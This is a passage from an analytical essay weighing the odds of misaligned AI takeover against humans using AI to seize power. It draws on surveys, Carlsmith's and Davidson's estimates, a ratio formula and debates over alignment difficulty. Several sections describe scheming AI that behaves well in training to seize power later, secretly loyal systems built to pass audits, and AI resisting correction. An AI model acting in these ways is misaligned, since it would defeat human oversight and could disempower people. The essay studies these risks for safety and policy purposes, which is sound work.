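| War, misuse and everything under "other", from the later post | 51% | 49% | About 1 |

The takeover-to-misuse ratio was therefore about 3. This counts the easy-to-measure goals scenario as AI takeover, which is debatable because humans lose only some of their influence and no AI system has to seize anything. Many people would now call the scenario gradual disempowerment. Excluding it lowers the takeover share to 32% and the ratio to about 2.

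### Where respondents put dictators

Misuse includes terrorism as well as power grabs. If half of the misuse share were destruction for its own sake, the ratio of takeover to the remaining misuse would double to about 6.

Respondents could also have counted power grabs under other headings. A government that used AI to conquer the world would belong under war. Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* treats the survey's misuse category as mainly terrorism and other destructive uses of weapons. Martin read every description that respondents wrote of their "other" scenarios and created a separate totalitarianism category for those that described a stable but terrible world. Astral Codex Ten, by contrast, describes misuse as including a dictatorship that crushes dissent forever and billionaires who become a permanent oligarchy. Both writers had access to unpublished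 results and disagreed about where dictatorship belongs, so respondents probably disagreed too.

Power grabs could account for at most everything outside the three takeover scenarios, which gives the ratio of about 1 in the last row of the table. The true ratio is surely higher, because that row counts every war and every accident under "other" as a power grab. The survey therefore makes it unlikely that the group, on average, thought power grabs more likely than AI takeover, but it doesn't show whether the group's average ratio was 2 or 20.

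One person can rate the risks of misuse and power grabs very differently, as Martin does. Leaving aside takeover by misaligned AI, he considers war the biggest threat among disasters that people cause. He rates stable worldwide totalitarianism as implausible, partly because totalitarian states are rare, and expects a modest increase in authoritarianism instead.

### Opposed camps behind similar medians

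Most of the 75 researchers divided their probability unevenly, even though the five medians are close together. Eighty-nine percent gave 10% or less to at least two of the options, and 64% gave 10% or less to at least three. Each option also received 70% or more from at least one researcher.

So at least one person put 70% or more on misuse, which leaves at most 30% for takeover and gives a takeover-to-misuse ratio below 0.5. At least one other put 70% or more on the superintelligence scenario alone, which gives a ratio above 2. (Both calculations assume that the person's answers added up to 100%.) Averages hide this kind of disagreement. Ten researchers who all put 50% on takeover and 50% on misuse would have the same averages as a group in which five put 90% on takeover and 10% on misuse and five did the reverse, even though nobody in the second group thinks the two outcomes are equally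 likely.

The real respondents fell between those two groups. For each option, answers differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues calculated that the average difference would have been about 28 points if the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option.

Some of the disagreement followed professional lines. According to Astral Codex Ten, people in government and policy worried more about war and misuse, while technical people worried more about alignment failures. The blogger estimated the gap from a graph as roughly 10% versus 15% and called it small in absolute terms, but it has a larger effect on the ratio of takeover risk to misuse risk. If technical people gave 15% to each of the three takeover scenarios and 10% to misuse, their ratio would be 4.5, while policy people who gave 10% to each takeover scenario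 and 15% to misuse would have a ratio of 2. A survey's average ratio could therefore change substantially if more people from one profession were invited.

The blogger was surprised that war and misuse hadn't ranked well ahead, since humans with weaker AI would have the first opportunity to wreck the world even if every fear about superintelligence is correct. This seems a good reason to expect misuse to come earlier, but a weaker reason to think it more likely, since most misuse would stop short of an existential catastrophe.

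The respondents had little faith in their own numbers. Asked to rate their confidence from 0, for answers picked at random, to 6, for the sort of certainty one has about a fair die, the median respondent chose 2. Many had also changed their minds: 69% had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. With that much movement before 2020, their answers are poor evidence of what the same people would say now.

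### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

No survey, expert panel or forecasting question published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked the same people for the probabilities of both AI takeover and human power grabs on the same terms. Several come close enough that readers might be tempted to calculate a ratio from them.

The most widely quoted survey question lumps the two outcomes together. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results as a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 answers. A world dictatorship would disempower nearly every human but not the dictator, so it's unclear whether respondents should have counted it. The same paper reports that before a Harvard talk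 on the subject, people who had chosen to attend gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of the question.

The organisers of a February 2026 meeting for people who work on existential risk published survey answers from 59 people, whose median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. The organisers separated AI takeover from human takeover only when they asked whether various problems should get more or less effort, on a scale from −2 to +2. AI-enabled human takeover averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14.

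These scores don't show that the respondents thought power grabs more likely. Someone who considers AI takeover five times as likely might still want the next researcher to study coups if hardly anyone is studying them. One respondent explained that the answers mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected. People who expected AI capable of doing nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while the rest leaned towards less. A critic complained that the organisers had invited like-minded people and recommended reading that argued for more attention to human takeovers. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading any.

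Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) come closest to providing a pair of matching probabilities, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts for a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would do by 2030.

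| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | AI misalignment | Power centralisation | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 17% | 18% | About 0.9 |
| With practical, cost-effective safeguards | 9% | 11% | About 0.8 |

This is weaker support for the parity view than it looks, because neither category matches the outcomes compared here. Power centralisation includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits and rising inequality. Misalignment includes any AI behaviour that conflicts with its designers' goals, whether or not the AI gains control of anything. A catastrophe could be a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or "authoritarian lock-in", so an expert who expected AI monopolies to cost consumers that much would have raised the power centralisation figure without imagining a coup.

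The two figures also come from different sets of experts, because experts rated only the risks they knew about. Of these, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment and only 80 in power centralisation. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 25% for power centralisation under business as usual. One expert called power centralisation the most persistent risk because the organisations building AI often gain from it, and technical measures alone can't easily change that.

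National security officials have given a higher number for loss of control. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American practitioners between April and July, most of them current or former government employees. The median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Only one in four respondents gave a probability of 10% or more to a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050, so most evidently had something much milder than AI takeover in mind when they answered the question about control.

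Among the same practitioners, 72% placed adversarial misuse in their top three threats, more than any other threat, and 39% included humans gradually ceding agency to AI. These percentages count respondents, so neither they nor their ratio measures how likely the threats are. The examples of adversarial misuse were biological and cyber weapons, and the question was about threats to US national security, so respondents may not have thought to mention a domestic power grab, such as an American president using robots against Congress.

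The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of both mass death and dictatorship from a panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert gives a 5% chance that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2050. On the same assumption, experts give about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies turn authoritarian by 2040.

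Dividing 5% by 25% gives 0.2, but this would be the wrong ratio of takeover risk to power-grab risk for several reasons. People using AI weapons could cause the deaths, and an AI takeover that left everyone alive would not count toward the 5%. A democracy can decay through ordinary politics, without anyone using AI to seize power, and two authoritarian countries would fall far short of a world dictatorship. The second forecast is still relevant to the misuse-centred view, because experts expected no such change when forecasting without assuming rapid progress. They seem to think that fast AI progress would itself be bad for democracy.

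Other forecasts cover only the human side of the risk. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, posted the question *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* in 2024, and 55 forecasters gave a combined probability of 10%. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts in 2026 and found that almost 70% expected the leading AI companies to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035. A company could become a military power or a powerful nonstate actor without breaking the law.

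## Probability models built from steps and routes

Survey respondents rarely explain how they got their numbers, so it's hard to tell which of their beliefs would have to change for the numbers to change. Other forecasters show their working, either by multiplying the probabilities of steps that would all have to happen or by adding up the probabilities of different routes to the same outcome. The best-known calculation for AI takeover multiplies steps, while a detailed recent one for power grabs adds routes. This difference in method can distort the ratio between the two risks' estimates.

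### Routes to rule by fewer than 25 people

nonplus, writing in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, divides the 23% chance of rule by fewer than 25 people among several routes, all of which assume superintelligence and solved alignment. The numbers are a mixture of gut estimates and the output of a simple model, which itself runs on more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges around them are wide.

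In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. If its ruler already controls the army, the courts and the press, he doesn't need a coup at home and only needs his country to get far enough ahead of the others. In the other route, the head of government of a democracy works with a leading AI company, which provides the AI, while the head of government provides troops, police and the legal authority to deal with people who object.

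Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%. They are less likely mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The other routes add up to about 15 percentage points, and most of the 23% total involves a head of government, who is also the person best placed to stop a company.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, gives a reason to think 8% might be too low. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, governments will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, until every country's military depends on it completely. A government might then have to rely on a company's own AI to restrain that company. For now, it could turn to a competitor's AI, because the leading companies are within a few months of each other. But Cotra thinks the situation would be especially precarious if AI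 began to improve itself very quickly, even if misalignment weren't a problem.

The limit of 25 people excludes cases in which a democracy uses AI to dominate every other country while its own institutions survive. A commenter on Forethought's announcement of its coup report was more worried about that outcome than about coups, because everyone outside the leading country would have no say in what happened to them. The 23% could also include cases in which the rulers did nothing illegitimate, so it is only a reasonable proxy for the probability of a worldwide power grab.

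The probabilities of the routes can be added because the future can have only one final set of rulers. For example, if an American president and an AI company seized the United States together and then lost everything to a more advanced China, that future would count only toward the autocracy route.

### Davidson's two uncertain steps

Davidson's 10% for a coup in the United States comes from multiplication. When Filan asked him on AXRP why the number wasn't higher or lower, he went through roughly these steps:

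| Step | Davidson's judgement |
|---|---|
| Very few companies develop superintelligence | Likely |
| Power over it stays with those companies, or the government takes control | Likely, one way or the other |
| Company leaders use their AI to gain a bit more influence | Quite likely |
| A key executive does something egregious, such as ordering a secret loyalty | About 40% |
| The scheme works | About 40% |

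Davidson cited Elon Musk as an example of a leader using AI to gain a bit more influence, saying that Musk was altering the chatbot Grok's instructions so that it would promote political views he likes. Davidson called this a natural urge for anyone who controls such influential systems. Most executives might still be unwilling to give an AI a secret loyalty, and by the time that is feasible, the world may have recognized the danger and put checks in place.

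Even a willing executive could fail for technical reasons. Davidson expects hundreds of specialised systems to run different equipment, rather than one general-purpose model controlling every drone and robot directly. A company's secretly loyal AI would therefore have to help design all of these systems so that they ultimately answered to the same few people. Military contractors would review the designs, and the armed forces, already worried about Chinese spies in AI companies, would be looking for this sort of tampering. Davidson thinks building in these secret loyalties might be impossible.

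Two steps at 40% each have a combined probability of 16%. For the total to be 10%, the three likely steps must have a combined probability of about 63%, or roughly 85% each. That fits his description of them, though he gave a rough range and didn't claim to have calculated anything.

Both of the 40% steps mostly describe a coup by a company. A head of state can openly demand that military robots obey him, so he doesn't need a secret loyalty or a way to hide it inside hundreds of weapons systems. Davidson therefore wondered whether his figure should be higher. If a company coup and an executive coup each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 19%. If they tended to happen together, for instance because both depend on the public ignoring the danger, the total would be closer to 10%. nonplus thinks most of the risk involves a head of government, so the route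 missing from Davidson's calculation may be the larger one.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The standard example for AI takeover is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2021 while at Open Philanthropy. He divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

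| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI that outperforms humans at important tasks, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AI without a tendency to seek power than to build a flawed version that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some of the flawed systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
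| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The first two premises concern whether and why people would build the AI, and a power grab requires something similar. If both outcomes require them equally, they cancel out of the ratio between the probabilities of an AI takeover and a power grab. The last premise doesn't belong in the ratio either, because an AI takeover is still a takeover if it turns out well. Multiplying the middle three premises gives 40% × 65% × 40%, or about 10%, which is the number to compare with an estimate for power grabs that is also conditional on the AI existing.

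### What multiplying steps can hide

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2%, but Trump won. A candidate who survives the first three stages has shown that he is stronger than he looked, so his chance at the fourth should be much higher than it seemed at the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls failing to adjust for this the multiple-stage fallacy, and thinks people can make nearly anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps.

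Carlsmith knew about this danger and made each probability conditional on the earlier premises, which is hard to do properly. To judge his fifth premise, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage despite people's precautions. In that world, the precautions are probably worse and the AI more capable than we expect, but people would also have had an enormous warning. A forecaster who pictures today's world and asks how likely AI is to disempower humanity will leave out both considerations.

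Another problem is that a forecaster's doubts about different steps often have the same source. Suppose a forecaster considers two theories of how AI works equally likely. Each of six steps has a 90% chance under the first theory and a 10% chance under the second. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the six averages gives under 2%. But the correct method is to multiply the probabilities within each theory and then average the results. The first theory gives 53% and the second practically zero, so the answer is about 27%.

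Adding up routes can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Each route on a list tends to receive a few per cent just for being included, and a diligent writer can always think of another. The ratio of a takeover estimate made by multiplying steps to a power-grab estimate made by adding routes may therefore be too low, even if both estimates were made with equal care. A single chain of steps, such as Davidson's, also leaves out other ways to reach the same outcome. These errors have no obvious correction factor.

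### A formula for the ratio

Much of the disagreement between the camps is about whether people will build superintelligence without solving alignment. *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) includes this question in a decision tree. If alignment isn't solved, the result may be fatal, or the AI may care about people enough to stay out of their way. If people solve intent alignment, the result depends on how many superintelligent systems there are. The branch with only a few is called "power concentration", and it doesn't appear on the side of the tree where alignment fails.

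This tree leads to a simple formula. Assume that superintelligence arrives, and let:

- a = the probability that researchers solve alignment
- t = the probability of AI takeover if they don't
- g = the probability of a power grab if they do

Then, if AI takeover happens only when alignment fails and power grabs happen only when it succeeds:

P(AI takeover) = (1 − a) × t

P(power grab) = a × g

ratio = (1 − a)t ÷ (ag)

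nonplus's 23% can serve as g, since it assumes solved alignment. The values of a and t below are illustrative and don't belong to anyone in particular.

| Forecaster | a | t | AI takeover | Power grab | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 5% | 80% | 76% | 1% | About 66 to 1 |
| Middle | 70% | 50% | 15% | 16% | About 1 to 1 |
| Optimist | 90% | 30% | 3% | 21% | About 1 to 7 |

All three agree completely about what humans would do with AI that obeyed them. They disagree only about alignment and about what happens when it fails, but those disagreements are enough to make their overall figures for power grabs range from 1% to 21%. A reader who saw only the overall figures would think they disagreed widely about how presidents and chief executives would behave.

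The formula is easier to interpret in another form:

ratio = [(1 − a) ÷ a] × [t ÷ g]

The first bracket is the odds against solving alignment. The pessimist puts these at 19 to 1 and the optimist at 1 to 9, which changes the ratio by a factor of 171. The difference in t changes it by a factor of less than 3. Disagreement about g matters too, but usually less than disagreement about alignment. If the middle forecaster thought g was 5%, her ratio would be about 4, and if she thought it was 50%, her ratio would be about 0.4. Either value would move her out of the parity camp, but her ratio would still be far from the pessimist's.

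The two outcomes are equally likely when a = t ÷ (t + g). With t at 50% and g at 23%, that happens when the chance of solving alignment is about 68%. Any chance between about 52% and 81% keeps the ratio between 2 and 0.5. So someone who is moderately hopeful about alignment can hold the parity view without finely balanced beliefs.

Carlsmith's premises fit the formula fairly well. His third and fourth premises together give a 26% chance that AI systems seek power in seriously harmful ways, so a is about 74%, and his fifth premise gives a t of 40%. With nonplus's g, the ratio is about 0.6. If his later estimate doubled the chance of takeover without making advanced AI more likely, the ratio would be between about 1.2 and 1.9, depending on which premises changed. These ratios combine two people's beliefs, and Carlsmith was writing about AI that needn't be superintelligent. Still, a ratio so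 close to 1 is a little surprising from a report famous for its warning about AI takeover.

Someone who thinks the pessimist and the optimist are equally likely to be right should average their probabilities, not their ratios. This gives 40% for takeover and 11% for power grabs, a ratio of 3.6, whereas averaging the ratios would give about 33. Even modest doubt can lower an extreme ratio a lot. If the pessimist gave the optimist only a one-in-ten chance of being right, her ratio would fall from 66 to about 22.

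Two kinds of outcome don't fit neatly into the formula. In one, AI is value-aligned, meaning that it follows a general system of values instead of its operator's wishes. Some participants in the forum discussion of AI-enabled coups hoped that such AI would refuse to help a would-be dictator. If it refused in half of the middle forecaster's solved cases, her probability of a power grab would fall to 8% and her ratio would rise to about 1.9. Another participant replied that a value-aligned AI might be impossible to correct if its values turned out to be terrible, and that it would probably begin by taking over the world, since many people would always disagree with it and it couldn't impose its values otherwise. This would count as AI takeover if its builders hadn't wanted it to rule, but if they had, it would be odd to blame a failure of alignment.

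The formula also leaves out gradual disempowerment. The optimist's probabilities for takeover and power grabs add up to 24%, but the other 76% may include bad outcomes too. Kulveit and colleagues argue that leaders at every level will be under pressure to give AI more of their work and decisions, and that competitors who give in will replace those who resist. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

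### Power grabs with imperfectly aligned AI

A power grab doesn't strictly require solved alignment, although assuming that it does is convenient. An AI system could be unreliable in many ways without trying to take over, and a president might be able to seize power with a robot army that usually obeys him. A small group might also seize power with AI that is less capable than superintelligence and easier to control, then ban anyone from building more capable AI.

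To allow for such cases, let h be the probability that a small group gains lasting control even though researchers haven't solved alignment. The formula becomes:

ratio = (1 − a)t ÷ [ag + (1 − a)h]

No published estimate of h exists. One simple guess is that when alignment fails but the AI doesn't take over, people are as likely to grab power as they would be with aligned AI. Then h = (1 − t) × 23%, or about 5% for the pessimist, 12% for the middle forecaster and 16% for the optimist.

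| Forecaster | Power grab, original formula | Power grab, with h | Original ratio | Ratio with h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 1.2% | 5.5% | 66 | 14 |
| Middle | 16% | 20% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Optimist | 21% | 22% | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The correction hardly affects two of the forecasters, but it cuts the pessimist's ratio by almost four-fifths. She thinks alignment has a 95% chance of failing, so even a small chance of a power grab in those cases adds more to the total than all the cases where alignment succeeds. Her original ratio of 66 to 1 depended less on her view of AI than on the assumption, which she might never have considered, that a power grab can happen only if alignment succeeds.

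If t is 80%, h can be at most 20%, which still leaves the pessimist's ratio at almost 4. She can reach the parity view only by lowering her estimate of how often unaligned AI takes over. Someone closer to MIRI's position might say that imperfectly aligned superintelligence leads to AI takeover 98% of the time, which leaves at most 2% for h and keeps the ratio above 30. So the important question for a pessimist is whether alignment could fail in a way that leaves a dictator safely in charge.

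These calculations count only lasting power grabs. If a dictator's AI later replaces him, the outcome counts toward t. But attempted power grabs depend on what people believe about alignment as well as on whether it works.

| | Researchers have solved alignment | Researchers haven't solved it |
|---|---|---|
| The plotter thinks they have | He may seize lasting power | He may win, and then lose power to the AI |
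| The plotter doubts it | He may hold back without needing to | He may hold back, with good reason |

Davidson said on AXRP that, for this reason, solving alignment wouldn't necessarily make AI-enabled coups much more likely. The exception is a world in which everyone knows that alignment is unsolved. A sensible president in that world wouldn't hand his army to AI, and a widely known solution would remove that deterrent.

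Filan wondered how confident a plotter would need to be that the AI had no hidden aims of its own. He suggested that even a company head who was 95% sure ought to be put off by the 5% chance of bringing about an AI takeover, since such people seem to have quite pleasant lives already. Davidson answered that the company might already have decided to release the same system to the public at that level of risk, and that teaching it to be secretly loyal wouldn't obviously make it more likely to be misaligned. He accepted, though, that a coup would also mean rushing the system into the armed forces.

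### What a successful coup says about alignment

Supporters of work on coups had argued that the work would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people were doing it. In the discussion under Forethought's announcement of its coup report, one commenter disagreed, arguing that a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen because it would end the race that causes most of the risk of AI takeover.

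Another commenter worked out when that would be true. Suppose human takeover loses 10% of the future's value and AI takeover loses nearly all of it. A coup that prevents a 30% chance of AI takeover then replaces an expected loss of 30% with a loss of 10%. On this reasoning, anyone who gives AI takeover more than a 10% chance should welcome a coup. The commenter noted that the argument assumes coups are equally likely in futures that would otherwise have led to AI takeover and in futures that would otherwise have had no takeover.

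Finnveden, one of the report's authors, disagreed with that assumption, while agreeing that AI takeover would be much less likely after a successful coup. An AI that could have kept power but hands it to the plotter is probably well aligned. So most successful coups happen in futures where AI takeover was already unlikely, and mainly replace futures in which nobody would have taken over. If the chance of AI takeover in those futures was only 5%, a coup makes things worse by replacing a loss of 5% with a loss of 10%.

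The original ratio formula contains an extreme form of this argument. If power grabs happen only when alignment is solved, a lasting power grab proves that alignment was solved. With the h term, a lasting power grab is only evidence that it was. The pessimist who learns that a dictator is truly in charge should raise her probability that alignment was solved from 5% to about 21%, and the middle forecaster should go from 70% to about 82%. An AI takeover is evidence that alignment was not solved.

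The participant who doubted that a leader's still being in office proves much also thought there was stronger evidence on the other side. Hardly anyone wants a coup, and there are practical ways to make one harder, such as protecting AI systems from theft and tampering and auditing them for hidden aims. Some of those measures would also reduce the risk of AI takeover. If a coup succeeds in the United States anyway, society has probably also failed to do basic alignment work.

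The weight each argument deserves probably depends on the kind of coup. If a company gives its AI a secret loyalty, gets it past every test and the AI still obeys the company afterwards, the company has shown an impressive ability to control AI, whereas a president who openly orders the army's robots to obey him has shown mainly that nobody could stop him. If, as nonplus expects, most of the risk involves heads of government, a typical coup may be weaker evidence than Finnveden suggested.

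They also disagreed about whether a coup would end the race to build AI. The participant expected reckless competition between countries to continue. Finnveden replied that AI must already be very capable if it can overthrow a government, so a country with a large lead could probably soon end the international race as well. He thought leaders willing to stage a coup at home would probably be willing to end the race too, but conceded that his argument fails if the race is close.

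### How preventing one outcome affects the other

The calculation changes again if some attempts at human rule fail. If an AI takeover counts as 10 units of harm and a lasting human takeover as 1, then 15 futures in which somebody uses AI to seize power and keeps control add up to 15 units. Preventing those coups reduces the harm only if fewer than 10% of those futures would then end in AI takeover, the commenter's threshold.

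Now suppose that in 5 of the 15 the AI removes the plotter and keeps power. The harm rises to 60, and preventing the coups is worthwhile unless 40% or more of the futures would have ended in AI takeover anyway. Someone who shares Davidson's view that human takeover may be worse than AI takeover has no reason to welcome a coup in either case.

A participant who defended the coup report's priorities gave reasons to expect many such failures. A plotter would probably train AI to hide its loyalties and beat every audit, rush it into the military without proper safeguards, and carry out an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them or having anyone else check them. All of these would help a misaligned AI. Misaligned AI could also gain influence by offering ambitious people more power, much as the participant believed the conquistadors had done in the Americas. If winning the AI race could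 make someone ruler of the world, everyone has a stronger reason to race, both to gain that power and to avoid living under someone else who has it.

Work on alignment also affects the probability of a power grab. In the original formula, raising a lowers the probability of AI takeover by t times the increase and raises the probability of a power grab by g times the increase. If the pessimist's estimate of the chance of solving alignment rises by ten points, takeover becomes 8 points less likely and a power grab 2.3 points more likely, which is a large improvement overall. For the optimist, the same increase makes takeover only 3 points less likely and a power grab 2.3 points more likely. If she also thought a power grab was 1.5 times as bad as AI takeover, the formula would imply that progress on alignment made the world worse.

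This odd conclusion mostly comes from assuming that dictators need alignment to be solved. With the h term included, the optimist already expects a good many power grabs when alignment fails, so raising a by ten points adds only about 0.7 points to the probability of a power grab, while the probability of AI takeover still falls by 3 points. The h term barely changed her ratio of AI takeovers to power grabs, but it greatly changes what she should think about alignment research.

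Forecasters who use any of these models to choose policies therefore need to ask how a measure changes a, t, g and h. Protection against tampering with an AI system should lower both g and t, because it stops an insider from adding a secret loyalty and makes it harder for a misaligned AI to pass its aims on to its successors. The same participant thought, with less confidence, that openness about what AI can do and what companies use their largest computers for would also reduce both risks. Someone who trusted one company to win the race and solve alignment might fear that openness would hinder it, but the participant didn't think any company deserved that much trust.

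Another commenter pointed out that leaders may respond to the danger of a coup by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies or by speeding up the race with China. Someone replied that this amounted to staging a coup before anyone else did. In the formula, such a response could raise g while its supporters believed they were lowering it.

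## Arguments about how hard alignment is

The takeover-to-grab ratio depends more on the chance of solving alignment than on any other number, and people disagree enormously about that chance. Bensinger and colleagues call the odds "extraordinarily low" for any superintelligence that companies build in the next decade. The blogger who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives guesses that imply a chance of about 91%. They disagree mainly about whether good behaviour from AI that people can still switch off is evidence of how AI will behave when they can't.

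### MIRI's three claims

Bensinger and colleagues begin by claiming that superintelligence will pursue goals, in the sense that it will keep steering the world toward particular outcomes whatever gets in the way, even if it has nothing like human desires. Their example is Stockfish, a chess program that plans ahead, adapts to every obstacle and never goes easy on an opponent. Long, unpredictable projects require the same persistence, and AI companies are trying to build it because it is worth a lot of money. This persistence does no harm if the system's goal is a good one, but the system will treat people as obstacles if they try to switch it off or change its goal, since either would leave the original goal unmet.

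MIRI also claims that current training won't give an AI a good goal. It distinguishes outer alignment, choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, getting an AI to adopt the goal its developers chose. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem. Stories about wishes that go wrong assume that the genie is trying to grant the wish, and developers can't yet get an AI to do even that. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red might care about red barns, but it might equally care about bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner. MIRI's favourite comparison is with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sugar and fat that served this purpose until junk food was invented.

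MIRI's remaining claim is that nobody could correct a superintelligence that had the wrong goal. Developers normally improve AI by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong, but a superintelligence would resist being fixed, and it would win. Testing it beforehand doesn't help much, because its behaviour when it has no chance of taking over may not predict its behaviour when it does, just as watching a politician play a board game wouldn't tell you whether he would abuse power. Training against visible signs of plotting might only teach the AI to hide them. To explain why the AI would win, Bensinger and colleagues ask readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as we do, and so get through about two centuries of work a week.

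MIRI's leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments soon respond aggressively. Ngo (2022), in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, makes the milder argument that AI as capable as humans will probably pursue very undesirable goals "without substantial action to prevent it". MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would be enough, because few people can tell a sound alignment proposal from a fatal one, and whoever ran the programme would have to find them among many others with strong reasons to oversell their ideas.

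### Why it might not matter who builds it

If all three claims are true, anyone who used a superintelligence to seize power would normally end up like Davidson's president, whose misaligned AI carries out his coup and later replaces him. The superintelligence would obey only until it had the weapons, computers and factories it needed for its own goal. An AI company or a well-meaning democracy would fare no better. Bensinger and colleagues write that nobody who builds an artificial superintelligence, or ASI, really has one: "the ASI has you." They compare it to a bomb that kills its maker and everybody else at an unpredictable time. In their view, beating a rival country to superintelligence protects no one, so they want a worldwide ban and have little interest in helping the right people win the race.

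This conclusion depends on all three claims. If a dictator could fix his AI after it misbehaved, or if training gave it the goal of serving him, he could keep the power he had seized. The conclusion also assumes methods like today's and applies only to superintelligence, not to power grabs with weaker AI. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, seems to think that the builder makes some difference. He says he wants "the smartest, wisest, most careful people" involved if anyone is going to build superintelligence, because human designers can anticipate problems in a way that evolution couldn't.

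A commenter on the essay by Bensinger and colleagues noticed that they seem to treat every goal as equally hard to instil. The commenter's counterexample was telling an AI to gather as much power as possible. An AI would probably want to do that whatever its other goals, so this goal should be easy to instil. A would-be dictator might therefore find it unusually easy to build AI that seizes power, but no easier than anyone else would to build AI that hands the power over to him.

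Another commenter doubted that any single system would end up in charge. They argued that markets and bureaucracies rule the modern world, and that advanced AI would consist of dozens or hundreds of competing designs, each running in thousands of copies or more. Competition can make selfish agents useful to others, as when bakers sell bread for their own profit. One reply was that most of the copies might come from a few scheming models. Copies of the same model share a goal, so they would have little reason to compete. Another reply was that AI firms much smarter than people could legally take everything from them through lobbying, advertising and small print. This second reply describes gradual disempowerment rather than a takeover.

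### Whether training shapes goals

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, AI researchers who run the website AI Optimists, deny MIRI's claim about training. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, they argue that developers have far more influence over an AI than parents have over a child. Developers train a model by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve its score. If a model were secretly planning murder, Belrose and Pope expect these adjustments to dismantle the parts doing the plotting and reuse them for the task the model is being trained on. They also think human values can't be very complicated, since children learn them within a few years.

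MikhailSamin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, rejects both points. An AI that wants something unrelated to human welfare will still try to score well in training if it understands that it has to. Its goal then makes no difference to its score, so gradient descent makes it better at scoring without changing the goal. A smart AI will also learn what people value, but it can know this without caring about it.

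Belrose and Pope's later paper, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), answers part of this by attacking an argument that Carlsmith set out in a report on scheming. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. The argument is that training will probably produce a schemer because a schemer could have almost any goal, while an AI that behaves well because it is aligned needs fairly specific goals, so there are more possible schemers.

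They show that the same reasoning gives a false prediction elsewhere. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 examples out of 100 million possible pairs. Such networks learn to add pairs that weren't in their training examples. Counting would have led us to expect a network that only memorised its examples, because nearly every function that gets those 992 sums right gets most of the others wrong. Another team deliberately produced networks that scored almost perfectly in training but no better than chance on new data. These bad networks are often very close to good ones, yet ordinary training avoids them.

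This is a good reply to arguments based on the number of bad goals, such as when Bensinger and colleagues compare possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose. It is a weaker reply to their worry about power, because the new sums looked much like the old ones, whereas a real opportunity to take over the world would be unlike anything in training. Belrose and Pope list it as an open question which of an AI's learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

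They also doubt that an AI has a goal apart from its behaviour. They think a trained AI is a collection of habits that different situations set off, and that "goal" is a word people use for some of the patterns. They imagine a hospital system that drafts plans for operations and picks the one that a second program rates as least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Even if it searched through a vast number of plans, it wouldn't blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. It would be more likely to find a plan that fooled the second program, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. MIRI would presumably answer that this system is harmless because it isn't much good at long projects, and that AI which is good at them will look more like Stockfish.

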